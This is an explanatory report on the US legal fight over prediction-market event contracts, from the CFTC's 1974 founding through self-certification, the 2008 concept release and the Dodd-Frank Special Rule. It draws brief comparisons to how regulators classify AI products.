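# What the legal fight over event contracts teaches AI regulators

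## What an event contract is and why its legal category matters

An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. The event can be an election result, a hurricane, a cut in interest rates or a football score. People trade these contracts with one another on prediction markets, which are exchanges much like those for shares or grain. The largest are Kalshi and Polymarket. For about four decades, US regulators, Congress and the courts have argued over whether event contracts are futures, swaps, research tools or bets, which affects who may regulate them. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates futures and most swaps, approved its newest rule on event contracts on 4 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026).

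### One contract in numbers

Suppose a prediction market lists a contract on whether the home team will win Sunday's football game, and a "yes" share trades at 62 cents. The share pays $1 if the team wins and nothing otherwise, so a buyer gains 38 cents or loses 62. A trader who thinks the team has a better than 62 percent chance of winning expects to profit by buying, and one who thinks the chance is lower expects to profit by selling. These trades push the price towards the traders' own estimates, and once buying and selling balance, the price can be read as a probability of about 62 percent. A "no" share, which pays $1 if the team does not win, should cost about 38 cents, because a "yes" share and a "no" share together always pay $1. Holders can also sell before the game ends. If the team scores and the price rises to 75 cents, the "yes" buyer can sell for a profit of 13 cents, whatever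 the final result.

The probability implied by a contract's price is only approximate. *Prediction markets* (Gerlacher and Cohen, 2026) cites a calculation by the statistician Harry Crane that differences in fees alone made the implied chance of a Kamala Harris victory in 2024 range from about 46 to 52 percent across four markets. Small traders also tend to overpay for longshots, according to the economist Eric Zitzewitz, quoted in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026).

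A sportsbook, a state-licensed business that takes bets on sports, would quote the same bet at about -163 in American odds, which means a bettor stakes $163 to win $100. The bettor breaks even if the team wins 62 percent of the time (163/263). A $62 stake wins $38, the same as 100 shares would on the exchange.

For the customer, the two are nearly the same bet, but the businesses behind them work differently. A sportsbook sets the odds, takes the other side of every wager and builds its margin into the prices. If it offers -163 on the home team, it might offer +137 on the visitors (a $100 stake wins $137), where a price without margin would be +163. To pay out $100 whichever team wins, it collects about $62 from bettors on the home team and $42 from bettors on the visitors, and keeps the extra $4.

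An exchange matches a "yes" buyer who pays 62 cents with a "no" buyer who pays 38 cents. The winner collects the dollar, and the exchange earns a fee. Gerlacher and Cohen report that on Kalshi's market in US gas prices, a trader who accepts a posted price pays a fee of $0.07 to $1.75 per 100 contracts, while a trader who posts a price and waits for a taker pays $0.02 to $0.44. Fees are usually highest for contracts priced near 50 cents, where the outcome is most uncertain.

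The other side of a trade is often a market maker, a professional firm such as Susquehanna or Jump Trading that posts prices to buy and sell all day and profits from the gap between them. The firm can lose money when news breaks. If a star player gets injured, whoever hears first can trade against its outdated price. A sportsbook protects itself by restricting customers who win too often, but a market maker cannot. Kalshi also has its own trading unit, which co-founder Luana Lopes Lara says gets no inside information and competes on price like anyone else. Critics argue that with so many professionals trading, these markets are not really peer-to-peer. Gerlacher and Cohen answer that the term describes how prices are formed. That is a fair point, but casual traders still lose, on average, roughly the fees plus the gap between buying and selling prices, much as casual bettors lose the sportsbook's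 margin. Either can be more expensive. Kalshi's odds on professional football were worse than the sportsbooks' in autumn 2025, but its odds on the college basketball tournament in spring 2026 were better, fees included.

### Hedging, speculation and price discovery

Exchanges defend event contracts as financial tools by pointing to uses beyond gambling. In *Prediction Markets*, the lawyers Mariotti, Campbell and colleagues (2026) give the example of a Louisiana property owner who buys a contract that pays if a hurricane makes landfall in the state. Suppose each contract costs 8 cents and pays $1, and a hurricane would leave the owner with $10,000 of uninsured repairs. The owner could buy 10,000 contracts for $800. If the hurricane comes, they pay $10,000, enough to cover the repairs. If it does not, the owner loses the $800 but has no hurricane damage to repair.

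That is hedging, which means accepting a small cost to offset a possible larger loss. The seller may have no house in Louisiana and may simply think that 8 percent is too high. That seller is a speculator, who puts up $9,200 and hopes to gain $800. Without speculators, the owner would have nobody to trade with. A hotel manager or an emergency planner who owns no shares can also look up the price and learn roughly how likely traders think a landfall is. Economists call this price discovery. In the Commodity Exchange Act, which the CFTC administers, Congress named managing price risk and discovering prices as reasons for regulating such markets nationally.

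The contract is an imperfect hedge. It still pays if a hurricane comes ashore 200 miles from the house, but the owner gets nothing if a storm just below hurricane strength takes the roof off.

It is hard to establish how much hedging takes place. Chernikova describes one case from April 2026, in which Greenlight Commodities, a Houston broker, arranged a trade for an environmental hedge fund on the outcome of California's carbon allowance auction. A Greenlight director told her that every trade the firm had brokered was a genuine hedge, but the firm had only about five active trading parties and generally does not know its clients' underlying positions. Finance and economics contracts together made up less than 1 percent of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days before 20 November 2026, while sports and combination contracts made up about 85 percent. These figures suggest that some traders hedge but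 most trading has another purpose.

### The size of the market

The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a rule the agency proposed in June, puts 2025 trading on CFTC-registered prediction markets at more than $25 billion. The US futures market had a notional value of about $31 trillion that year. The $25 billion excludes Polymarket's main exchange, which operates offshore and claims to block US users. Gerlacher and Cohen put Polymarket's 2025 volume at over $27 billion.

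Those figures are already far out of date. Kalshi alone traded about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about $68 billion of it in parlays, which combine several outcomes in a single bet (Gouker, 2026, *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings*). In one week of September, Kalshi had 80.5 percent of prediction market trading, according to ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026). The investment firm a16z crypto counted $123.6 billion across all prediction markets in October, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, as Basis Desk reported in *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026). Elections, which made the markets famous, are now a small part of this. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) reports $2.7 billion of trading on the 2026 elections, compared with $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections.

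Volume overstates the money at risk because exchanges count a contract at its $1 face value. A trader who spends five cents adds a dollar to the total, and the same contract adds another dollar when it changes hands or pays out. Sportsbooks count only what customers stake, and count it once. Gerlacher and Cohen cite an estimate by the research firm Eilers and Krejcik that US prediction markets took the equivalent of $2 billion in stakes in March 2026, when Kalshi's sports contracts alone had a volume of nearly $10 billion. The $2 billion is slightly less than the $2.3 billion that sportsbooks took in New York State that month.

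### The labels and what they change

The Commodity Exchange Act does not define "event contract", so a regulator or judge has to fit these contracts into a category that Congress made for something else.

A future is a contract to buy or sell a commodity, such as wheat, at a set price on a later date. The legal meaning of "commodity" is very broad. The definition in the U.S. Code lists farm products such as wheat, cotton, rice, potatoes and frozen concentrated orange juice, then adds all other goods and articles, and all services, rights and interests in which people deal in futures now or may do so later. That last category is nearly circular, since almost anything can become a commodity once somebody opens a futures market in it. The only exclusions are onions and film box-office receipts. The CFTC argues that the onion exclusion shows Congress names the things it wants to keep away from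 the agency, so courts should not invent further exceptions.

A swap is a category of derivative that Congress defined in 2010. It includes some contracts that pay out depending on an event with a potential economic consequence, and lawyers still disagree about how much that phrase covers. The CFTC holds that many event contracts, including sports contracts, are swaps.

Shares, bonds and options on shares are all securities. A contract that pays if a company's share price passes $200 closely resembles a share option, and it is not obvious which agency should regulate it. The Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets Legislation in the 119th Congress* (2026) notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the CFTC have asked for public comment on how to classify event contracts tied to securities.

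The Louisiana hurricane contract fails the test that federal regulators use to tell insurance from swaps, though it seems like insurance. According to the trade magazine Leader's Edge (2015), for a contract to be insurance under that test, the buyer must carry the risk of loss throughout, the payment cannot exceed the loss, and nobody may trade the contract. Anyone can buy the hurricane contract, whether or not they own a house. It pays a fixed sum, and the holder can sell it the next day. If it is a swap, then under the U.S. Code it is not insurance and no state may regulate it as insurance.

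That leaves the bet, which in the United States is mostly the business of the states and, on tribal land, of Native American tribes.

| If the contract is a… | Regulator | What the seller needs | Where and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future | CFTC | A CFTC licence as a designated contract market | Nationwide, from age 18 on the main prediction markets |
| Swap | CFTC, for most kinds | The same licence, to sell to the general public | As for a future |
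| Security | SEC; shared with the CFTC for futures on securities | SEC registration or an exemption | Nationwide |
| Insurance | State insurance departments | A licence in each state | Buyers with something to lose |
| Bet on sport | State gaming regulators; tribes | A licence in each state, plus gambling taxes | 39 states and the District of Columbia, generally from age 21 |

The gap between the swap row and the last row explains most of the litigation. Texas has no legal sports betting, and most states that do have it set the minimum age at 21. On the CFTC's reading of the law, an 18-year-old in Texas can still buy the 62-cent share on a phone. The exchange pays none of the state taxes that a sportsbook pays, and it need not follow state rules on advertising or on letting problem gamblers bar themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets* (2026) describes this as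 arguably a form of regulatory arbitrage, or arranging a product so that it falls under the lighter of two sets of rules. How much customers lose as a result is uncertain. Some early research suggests that they lose money faster on prediction markets than at sportsbooks, and researchers also dispute how well the states' protections work. The stakes are clearer for state governments, because whether an event contract is a trade or a wager determines whether they have any authority over the platforms at all, according to Hooshidary's briefing for state legislators, *Prediction Markets A New Frontier*.

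### Exclusive jurisdiction and preemption

Congress gave the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over futures and swaps that trade on its licensed exchanges. Read narrowly, this means only that no other agency regulates that trading, apart from the SEC where securities are involved. Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law, which prevails under the US Constitution. Judges recognise more than one form of it. Congress can write that a statute overrides state law. It can also regulate a subject so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room, which lawyers call field preemption. In conflict preemption, a single state law gets in the way of a federal one, and only that state law gives way.

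Mariotti and colleagues explain that under conflict preemption a state could still prosecute fraud on a prediction market but could not require the exchange to hold a state licence. Under field preemption the state could do neither within the field, and judges have to decide how far the field extends.

The CFTC maintains that its exclusive jurisdiction displaces any state law that regulates trading on the exchanges it oversees. It argues that Congress created the agency in 1974 to replace varying state rules with national ones. That argument has some historical support, but the CFTC is not a neutral interpreter, since it has sued states to defend its position. State gaming authorities reply that a sports contract is not a swap, so the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction does not cover it. They can also point to the Special Rule, a 2010 provision that lets the CFTC ban event contracts involving,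 among other things, activity that is unlawful under state law. Congress would have had little reason to mention state law there if it had meant to displace it.

### Why the history bears on AI

*Congress is scrambling to regulate prediction markets* (Axios, 2026) groups these markets with cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence as technologies that Congress struggles to keep up with. Axios made the comparison in passing, and the fuller version is an argument, not an established finding. It starts with how quickly the product grew. Kalshi listed no sports contracts before January 2025, and by late 2026 they dominated its trade. The CFTC oversees that trade under a statute whose definition of a commodity begins with wheat, much as officials now apply to chatbots laws that were written with medical devices or publishers in mind. Companies in both industries also have a large interest in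 how the law classifies their products. An exchange that persuades a court to classify its contracts as swaps gains a national market without gambling taxes, and an AI company can gain just as much from whether the law treats its chatbot as a product, a service or speech. One difference is that event contracts fell to a federal agency that already had exclusive jurisdiction over something similar, while no agency has that position for AI.

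## From prior approval to self-certification, 1974–2008

The CFTC got its exclusive jurisdiction because of an earlier dispute about gambling on grain. Merchants founded the Chicago Board of Trade in 1848 as a wholesale market, and within a few decades it became a futures market. In *Event Contracts Are a Step Too Far for Derivatives Regulation* (2025), Beylin explains the use of futures with the example of a farmer who sells wheat futures before the harvest. If the price of wheat then falls, the farmer earns less from the crop but makes up the difference on the futures.

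The farmer can do this without shipping any wheat to Chicago. Most futures traders close their positions before delivery and settle in money, which can look a lot like betting on the price of wheat. Some traders were gambling, including the customers of bucket shops, which took bets on the exchange's prices and never sent an order to the exchange. States spent decades applying their gambling laws to futures trading.

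Congress first tried to regulate futures in 1921 by taxing trades made away from approved exchanges, but the Supreme Court struck down the tax. Congress passed the Grain Futures Act in 1922 and renamed it the Commodity Exchange Act in 1936, when it also changed "grain" to "commodity". The 1974 amendments created the CFTC, gave it exclusive jurisdiction over futures, and expanded the definition of "commodity" to include services, rights and interests. Anyone who wanted to offer futures had to do it on an exchange that the agency had licensed.

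The CFTC quotes two senators from 1974 in its June 2026 proposal. Senator Clark warned at a hearing that regulation by the states alongside the federal government could lead to "total chaos". Senator Curtis explained that the drafters had struck out a limiting phrase in order "to assure that Federal preemption is complete". These statements are good evidence that Congress wanted to keep state gambling laws away from the futures exchanges. They are weaker evidence about event contracts, because the senators were thinking of markets like those in grain and the same Congress told the agency to ask what each new contract was for.

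### The economic purpose test

Between 1974 and 2000, an exchange needed the CFTC's approval for every futures contract it wanted to list. It had to show that trading in the contract "will not be contrary to the public interest". The House of Representatives had wanted exchanges to show that businesses could use the contract to hedge or to discover prices. The committee that reconciled the House and Senate bills chose the Senate's broader public-interest wording and explained that it included the House's "economic purpose" test. A contract therefore had to be useful to some businesses and do no wider harm. The House Agriculture Committee considered contracts that people would use almost entirely for speculation to be against the public interest.

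The CFTC turned this into instructions for exchanges in Guideline No. 1, issued in June 1975. An exchange had to show that commercial users of the commodity could reasonably be expected to use the contract for hedging or pricing more than occasionally. Pricing means using the futures price as a reference, as when a grain elevator offers farmers ten cents a bushel below the Chicago futures price.

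A contract that failed the old test was illegal everywhere, rather than being left to the states to regulate. The CFTC explained in its *Concept Release on the Appropriate Regulatory Treatment of Event Contracts* (2008), a request for public comment, that such a contract was still a future. Futures could trade only on a licensed exchange, and no licensed exchange could list this one. Beylin argues that today a contract that helps with neither hedging nor pricing lies outside the Commodity Exchange Act, and that state gambling law should govern it. This proposal draws on the purposes behind the old test but uses them to divide federal from state authority, which the test never did.

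The test had critics almost from the start. In 1976 an advisory committee set up by the CFTC recommended that the agency refuse a contract only if it found that trading in it would be against the public interest. The committee reasoned that futures prices guide decisions about production, storage and consumption, so any actively traded contract probably does some good unless it has a flaw, and a useless one would fail to trade. It also thought that making exchanges prove the benefit in advance would be hard and would slow innovation. In 1982 several exchanges argued against the test in Congress. Clayton Yeutter of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange told a House subcommittee that the marketplace should decide whether a lawful contract was useful, but Congress kept the test.

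The committee's argument worked well for the contracts of its day, whose prices mattered to farmers, millers and banks. It is less convincing as a general rule, because heavy trading shows that people want to trade a contract but not why they do, as with Kalshi's sports contracts.

In practice the agency approved a widening range of products. It allowed futures on mortgage-backed certificates in 1975, on a stock index in 1982 and on the consumer price index in 1985. It added catastrophe insurance and barge freight rates in 1992, the spring wheat yield of North Dakota in 1995, and an Atlanta temperature index in 1999. Nobody can own or deliver a temperature, but a power company that loses money in a mild winter can use such a contract to recover some of it.

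One of the products, a catastrophe option listed by the Chicago Board of Trade, was effectively an event contract. It paid a fixed amount if insured property damage in a given region passed $10 billion within a set time, and otherwise paid nothing. It resembled the Louisiana hurricane contract. The CFTC's staff saw no special problem with it, because insured losses have predictable economic consequences.

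The test meanwhile became easier to pass. In 1992 the agency stopped asking exchanges to show separately that businesses would hedge with a contract or use it to set prices, reasoning that businesses would usually use a contract with sensible terms in these ways. It shortened the guideline again in 1999.

The CFTC has given conflicting accounts of whether the test ever blocked a contract. In 2008 it wrote that the test "was used to prohibit the trading of certain contracts". In June 2026 it wrote that no standard for economic purpose "has ever been applied to prohibit any futures contract". Neither document names a rejected contract, so it is hard to tell which is right. The 2026 statement supports the CFTC's argument that Congress did not revive the test in 2010. Refusals were evidently rare, if there were any. But a count of refusals leaves out the contracts that exchanges didn't file on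 their lawyers' advice, and nobody has a record of those.

### The Iowa markets and their letters

The first well-known modern event contracts in the United States date from 1988, when economists at the University of Iowa opened the Iowa Political Stock Market, where people bought shares in presidential candidates with their own money. After the election, each share paid $2.50 times the candidate's fraction of the popular vote, so a share in a candidate with 40 percent of the vote paid $1. Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues (1992), in *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market*, found that the market forecast the 1988 result better than the opinion polls did, which was surprising because many of the traders showed clear bias in their judgments. They suggested that traders at the margin, rather than the average trader, set the price, and that enough of those marginal traders were unbiased.

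The early markets had about 200 traders each, and the university ran the American ones only in Iowa, where the state attorney general's office had given assurances that they broke no state law. For 1992 the economists wanted to bring in about 20 universities and accept traders nationwide. George Neumann, one of the founders, wrote to the CFTC in December 1991 to ask whether this would put them under federal regulation. He described the shares as more like futures than stocks, even though trading futures off a licensed exchange was illegal.

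The CFTC's reply (1992) was a no-action letter, in which an agency's staff say they will not recommend enforcement against a described activity. The Division of Trading and Markets reasoned that letting the market run without a licence would not be contrary to the public interest, echoing the test for new futures. It relied on Neumann's statements that the purpose was purely academic, the four professors in charge took no pay, and nobody would advertise. He also said that there would be fewer than 1,000 traders, mainly students and faculty, that none could put in more than $500, and that typical stakes were $25 or less.

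The staff gave no opinion on whether the market broke any state's law, and told Neumann to check for himself whether institutions in other states could take part. The letter expressed the view of one division and did not bind the five-member Commission. The staff's answer might also change if the facts did.

A broader letter replaced it in June 1993. It covered contracts on elections, economic indicators and some exchange rates, allowed between 1,000 and 2,000 traders in any one market, and kept the $500 limit and the ban on profit. The staff declined to cover contracts on company earnings and referred that question to the SEC. They wrote the letter "without asserting jurisdiction", as the CFTC later put it, so the university had the agency's permission, but the agency had not decided whether such permission was required.

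This was good enough for a research project. In early 2000 the University of Iowa reported almost 4,000 trader accounts holding about $86,000 in total, or some $22 each, so little money was at stake if something went wrong. But the letter was of little use to a company, because it depended on nobody profiting from running the market. When another academic market, PredictIt, asked for similar treatment in 2014, the staff gave it a letter modeled on Iowa's that left the same legal questions open.

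### The 2000 Act and self-certification

In December 2000 Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act in response to concerns about swaps, not event contracts. Banks and other large institutions had built an enormous business in these privately arranged deals, and a presidential working group had warned in 1999 that their legal status was uncertain. The act freed most swaps from the requirement to trade on an exchange. It also gave the exchanges much of the flexibility they had asked for in 1982.

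Congress repealed the requirement that an exchange show each contract was not contrary to the public interest, which also ended the economic purpose test. It replaced the requirement with general duties called core principles. For example, an exchange must list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, and it must watch its own market for abuse. An exchange has to show only once, when it applies for its licence, that it can meet these duties.

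After that, the exchange can add contracts by self-certification:

1. The exchange writes the terms of the contract, such as the event, the source that will decide whether it happened, and the payment.
2. Its own staff check those terms against the Commodity Exchange Act and the CFTC's rules.
3. It sends the CFTC a written certification that the contract complies. The agency must receive this at least one business day before trading starts.
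4. Trading opens. A contract filed on Monday can trade on Tuesday.

An exchange that wants more certainty can still ask for approval in advance. If the CFTC's staff object to a certified contract, the agency can suspend the listing while it pursues a case for false certification or a petition to change the terms, or it can bring an enforcement action. Before 2000 an exchange with a doubtful contract had to persuade the agency, and the contract could not trade in the meantime. Afterwards the agency had to find the problem and build the case, often while customers were already trading.

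In 2010, Richard Shilts, then the CFTC's director of market oversight, said that because of the act his staff did not routinely consider the economic purpose of a proposed contract (quoted in Green and Breggia, 2023, *Regulation of Event Contracts Markets*). They looked mainly at whether someone could manipulate it.

If the economic purpose test really had stopped nothing, Congress gave up very little by repealing it. But prior approval also required a federal official to review a new kind of product and reach a decision before the public could buy it. That requirement mattered little for another interest rate future, but more for a product that 50 states might regard as a bet.

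The same act gave event contracts a clearer place in the statute by defining a new class of "excluded commodity", which includes an occurrence or contingency that the parties cannot control and that has a financial, commercial or economic consequence. A hurricane plainly qualifies. Whether an election or a football game qualifies depends on how large the consequence must be, which Congress did not specify.

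### HedgeStreet

In February 2004 the CFTC licensed HedgeStreet as a designated contract market and a clearinghouse. The agency says this was the first prediction market to hold an exchange licence. Ordinary people could trade small amounts there, and the exchange did not need an academic purpose or a ban on profit.

HedgeStreet's "Event contracts" were mostly about prices. In March 2008, the company used the self-certification procedure to change the payout terms of seven of them, all on crude oil, gold, silver or exchange rates (HedgeStreet, 2008). Each paid out if the price met a stated condition.

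Beylin suggests that the CFTC was unjustified in allowing HedgeStreet's contracts because their payment, unlike a future's, does not rise and fall with the price of the asset. Suppose a jeweller who buys gold wants protection against a price above $900 an ounce. A future bought at $900 gains $1 an ounce if gold reaches $901 and $50 if it reaches $950. A contract that pays $100 if gold closes above $900 pays the same in both cases, which is too much in the first and perhaps too little in the second, depending on how much gold the jeweller needs. The jeweller could come close to the future's result by buying a series of contracts at $900, $910, $920 and higher. That is a clumsy way to hedge, but the contracts let someone with $50 take part, whereas a standard gold future covers 100 ounces.

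For a 2008 release, the CFTC defined event contracts in a way that left most of this out. It excluded contracts that closely follow market prices, such as all-or-nothing options on crude oil or exchange rates, which it called "unambiguously subject to CFTC regulation". So HedgeStreet's licence had settled little about contracts on elections or sports. HedgeStreet later tried to list election contracts under its new name, Nadex.

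### The 2008 concept release

By the middle of the decade, many other websites offered contracts like the Iowa market's. The economists Hahn and Tetlock counted more than 23, including TradeSports, which covered politics, weather and entertainment as well as sport. From 2005 the CFTC's staff received a stream of requests for guidance, and in May 2008 the agency published its concept release. According to Arnold & Porter's *CFTC Considers Regulation of Prediction Markets* (2008), such a release is often the first step when a federal agency is considering new rules.

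The CFTC asked 24 questions about whether it had jurisdiction over event contracts, whether it should exempt some of them, and what to do about gambling and the state laws against it. Its examples included presidential elections, the length of celebrity marriages, and declarations of war. Some of the questions closely matched the disputes of the next 18 years. The agency asked what objective factors could separate a proper event contract from "the functional equivalent of gambling", and whether it should prohibit contracts on assassinations or terrorism. It also asked whether political contracts deserved special treatment, and whether no-action letters like Iowa's were a good way to create certainty.

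It also described a way to regulate without settling the jurisdiction question. Under section 4(c) of the Commodity Exchange Act, the CFTC can exempt a class of transactions from parts of the law, and attach conditions, without deciding whether they are futures. The CFTC could have written the Iowa limits on stakes and number of traders into a rule open to anyone. But the act overrides state gambling and bucket shop laws for transactions exempted this way, whereas a no-action letter left those laws in place.

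The CFTC's *Comment File for Federal Register Release 73 FR 25669* (2008) lists 31 letters, including ones from HedgeStreet, the Irish prediction market Intrade, the economists Vernon Smith and Robin Hanson, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's parent company, the board of the Iowa markets, the SEC, and a group of stock and options exchanges. Microsoft's letter came nine months after the deadline. Most of the letters were friendly to event contracts, according to Green and Breggia. Intrade's chief executive argued that the agency's mandate to support price discovery and risk management justified embracing them, in a letter reproduced in Midas Oracle's *What InTrade CEO John Delaney told the CFTC about event markets*. HedgeStreet made a similar case for election contracts, arguing that businesses might want to hedge the economic consequences of elections. Masse, in *Chris Masse's first comment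 to the CFTC on event markets*, welcomed HedgeStreet's argument but noted that the company had not said whether it applied to other subjects.

A joint letter from law professors, economists and others asked the CFTC above all to do no harm. The signatories wanted it to extend the kind of protection Iowa had and to keep any rules clear and limited, according to Knowledge Problem's *Prediction Market Petitioners Urge CFTC to "First, Do No Harm"*.

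No state gambling regulator, state attorney general, tribe, casino or sports league appears on the list. Many of the commenters wanted to run or use these markets, and almost none would later sue over them. The CFTC had invited state authorities to comment and had asked directly about overriding their laws. Those authorities may not have noticed, or may not have thought a market in celebrity marriages was worth commenting on.

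No rule followed. The CFTC said in 2026 that it had taken no further action "at that time", but gave no reason. The timing suggests that the financial crisis interrupted the work. Comments closed in July 2008, Lehman Brothers collapsed in September, and Congress was soon rewriting the law on swaps.

### What silence gained and cost

Staying silent let the CFTC avoid a fight with the states over gambling at a time when no large business depended on the result. It also spared the agency from writing a rule that would soon have been outdated, because a rule from 2008 or 2009 would have had to treat event contracts as futures or options, and in 2010 Congress added the swap definition that the agency now mainly relies on. Silence also left the agency free to change its position. In 2008 it wrote that event contracts generally do not relate to broad measures of economic activity, but it now argues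 in court that sports contracts have enough economic consequence to be swaps.

In 2008 the CFTC could have written a rule that distinguished contracts on hurricanes from contracts on football. Few companies would have lost much, because the Iowa market capped stakes at $500 and the main licensed exchange traded gold and currencies. A court reviewing the rule would also have had a record of the agency's reasons. The lack of a rule caused problems later, because self-certification worked as Congress had designed it and the exchange that wanted to sell a new event contract was the first to judge whether the law allowed it.

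Enforcement did not fill the gap. In 2005, the CFTC ordered TradeSports' parent company, Trade Exchange Network, to stop offering unlicensed options to Americans. When it sued that company and Intrade in 2012, it again chose contracts on gold, oil and economic statistics, where its authority was clear, and left Intrade's election contracts out of the complaint. That was a sensible way to win a case, but it did not settle whether the CFTC had authority over election contracts.

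A rule might not have lasted, since exchanges could have challenged it and a later commission could have repealed it. But the questions remained, and for years the 2008 release was the agency's most thorough attempt to ask them. Kalshi began listing sports contracts in January 2025. That March, the CFTC's acting chairman, Caroline Pham, told an industry conference that the agency was "currently deliberating" whether to reopen the release for comment (Kulkin and Rahill, 2025, *CFTC Regulation of Binary Event Contracts*).

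## Congress and the CFTC set limits, 2010–2012

In the spring of 2010, while Congress was rewriting the law on swaps, two companies asked the CFTC to let them sell contracts on how much new films would earn. Media Derivatives proposed a futures contract and an option on *Takers*, due in cinemas that August. The option would pay $5,000 if the film's opening-weekend revenue exceeded a stated figure, according to the CFTC (2010). Cantor Exchange proposed contracts on *The Expendables*.

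The agency did not want exchanges to list these contracts by self-certification. When it licensed Media Derivatives as an exchange in April, the CFTC (2010) announced that the company had agreed to submit each new class of contract for approval because the products were novel. This restored prior approval for that one exchange.

The companies said the film industry could use the contracts for hedging. Their opponents, among them the Motion Picture Association of America, replied that the contracts were unprecedented and open to manipulation, according to FOW's *Movie futures decision splits the CFTC*. The worry about manipulation was reasonable, because a studio decides how many screens show its film on opening weekend, and under the proposed limit of 25,000 options a single trader could in principle have collected $125 million.

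In June the commissioners approved the *Takers* contracts by three votes to two, as TheWrap reported. Chilton (2010), who dissented, called them "Popcorn Prediction Markets" in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton on MDEX Application* and argued that box-office receipts were not a commodity. The majority considered receipts a measure of economic activity, like the snowfall totals and unemployment claims on which exchanges already listed contracts. An independent company would collect the figures, and any large trader who also controlled a film's marketing budget, release date or number of screens would have to tell the exchange about those decisions. Congress had repealed the economic purpose test in 2000, but the studios' complaints led the commissioners to look for a hedging use anyway, and they found one because the industry's profits depend directly on ticket sales.

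By then Congress was already moving to stop the contracts. Senator Blanche Lincoln chaired the committee that oversees the CFTC. She had added a ban on film futures to her derivatives bill on the day Media Derivatives got its licence, according to a Bloomberg story quoted in Knowledge Problem's *Will the CFTC Allow the Newly Approved Box Office Futures Exchange*. In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its overhaul of financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. The act removed box-office receipts from the definition of a commodity, along with "any index, measure, value, or data related to such receipts", and nobody ever traded the contracts.

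The ban worked very well at stopping one product. Anyone can recognise a box-office receipt, the ban leaves the CFTC no discretion, and it took effect before any customer held a position. But it depended on an organised industry with a reason to complain, and it covered only films. Beylin lists later contracts on how long a Taylor Swift album would stay on top of the Billboard 200 chart, and on how many MIT professors the investor Bill Ackman would accuse of plagiarism. Ackman has much more control over his own accusations than a studio has over a film's opening weekend. Congress had banned the film contracts without adopting any new rule about events that one person controls.

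The CFTC now takes the exclusion as a sign that it was right to call receipts a commodity, presumably because Congress would not need to exclude something that was never a commodity. But Congress may just as easily have wanted to end an argument that had split the commissioners three to two.

### The Special Rule, clause by clause

Dodd-Frank, which also contained the new definition of a swap, gave the CFTC a more general power over event contracts through the Special Rule. The rule covers contracts on an "excluded commodity", a class Congress created in 2000, if they depend on whether, or to what extent, something happens. It does not cover contracts on changes in certain prices and rates.

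The listed activities are terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, activity that is unlawful under any federal or state law, and "other similar activity" that the CFTC determines by rule to be contrary to the public interest. The last item lets the agency extend the list, but it had never done so by June 2026.

If the CFTC finds that a contract involves one of these activities, it "may determine" that the contract is contrary to the public interest. It needs both findings to block the contract, and it is not required to begin a review. Under the Special Rule alone, even a contract on an assassination stays legal until the commissioners act. A contract on a hurricane involves none of the listed activities, so the CFTC would need another ground to stop it, such as a risk of manipulation.

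Once the agency finds against a contract, no exchange it regulates may list the contract and no clearinghouse may clear it. The agency has 90 days to decide. It can ask the exchange to suspend trading in the meantime, but the statute does not require the exchange to agree.

Reed Smith's *NFL futures contracts and the future of contracts that may involve gaming* compares this power to the much broader one the CFTC had when exchanges needed its prior approval. The two powers are only partly alike, because under the Special Rule the agency has to justify a prohibition and can impose one only on contracts involving the listed subjects.

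### How Congress wrote it

The Special Rule first appeared on 29 April 2010, in a substitute amendment by Senators Dodd and Lincoln. A draft from two weeks earlier did not contain it, and the Senate report published on 30 April does not mention it. The rule's text never changed after it first appeared.

Haste may explain a mistake in the exception for prices and rates. The exception refers to commodities described in "section 1a(2)(i)" of the Commodity Exchange Act, but no such section exists, and section 1a(2) defines a federal banking agency. The CFTC thinks Congress meant section 1a(19)(i), which lists interest rates, exchange rates, securities and measures of inflation. On that reading, a contract on next month's inflation figure falls outside the Special Rule. That reading makes sense because exchanges had listed contracts on such things since the 1980s. A 2020 House bill would have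 corrected the reference, but the error is still in the statute.

The word "gaming" caused far more trouble because Congress did not define it. It can mean playing a game or gambling. If it means playing a game, a contract on the Super Bowl involves gaming and a contract on an election does not. If it means gambling, an election contract may involve gaming too, because buying one resembles placing a bet.

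The only recorded discussion of the provision is a short exchange on the Senate floor on 15 July 2010, when the wording was already final. Senator Dianne Feinstein complained that since 2000 traders had bet billions of dollars on derivatives with no commercial purpose. She wanted the CFTC to be able to treat a contract as gaming if people used it mainly to speculate. Lincoln answered that the agency "needs the power to, and should" prevent contracts that exist predominantly to enable gambling. She said contracts on events such as the Super Bowl, the Kentucky Derby and the Masters golf tournament "would be used solely for gambling".

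A week later, Hamilton (2010), in *Lincoln-Feinstein Colloquy Reveals that CFTC Should Prohibit Event Derivatives Contracts*, took the colloquy at face value and read it as support for banning such contracts. Tribes that oppose sports contracts have quoted it in court. The CFTC went further in 2012 and concluded that Congress had meant to bring back the economic purpose test.

In 2026 the CFTC took the opposite view, arguing that the two senators were talking about different things. On its reading, Feinstein meant the derivatives she blamed for the financial crisis, while Lincoln was describing contracts that somebody might invent and never adopted Feinstein's test. The CFTC also argues that Congress knew an exchange could list a Super Bowl contract and chose to give the agency discretionary power over it instead of banning it.

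Lincoln now supports this second reading. In 2025 she joined six other former members of Congress in a court brief supporting Kalshi (O'Boyle, 2025, *Ex-Senator*). They argued that Congress must have meant federal law to govern gambling contracts, because she had looked to the CFTC to stop them. The brief disclosed that Kalshi pays her consulting company a retainer. In an April 2026 letter to the CFTC, she named the Super Bowl as an event with "strong commercial value".

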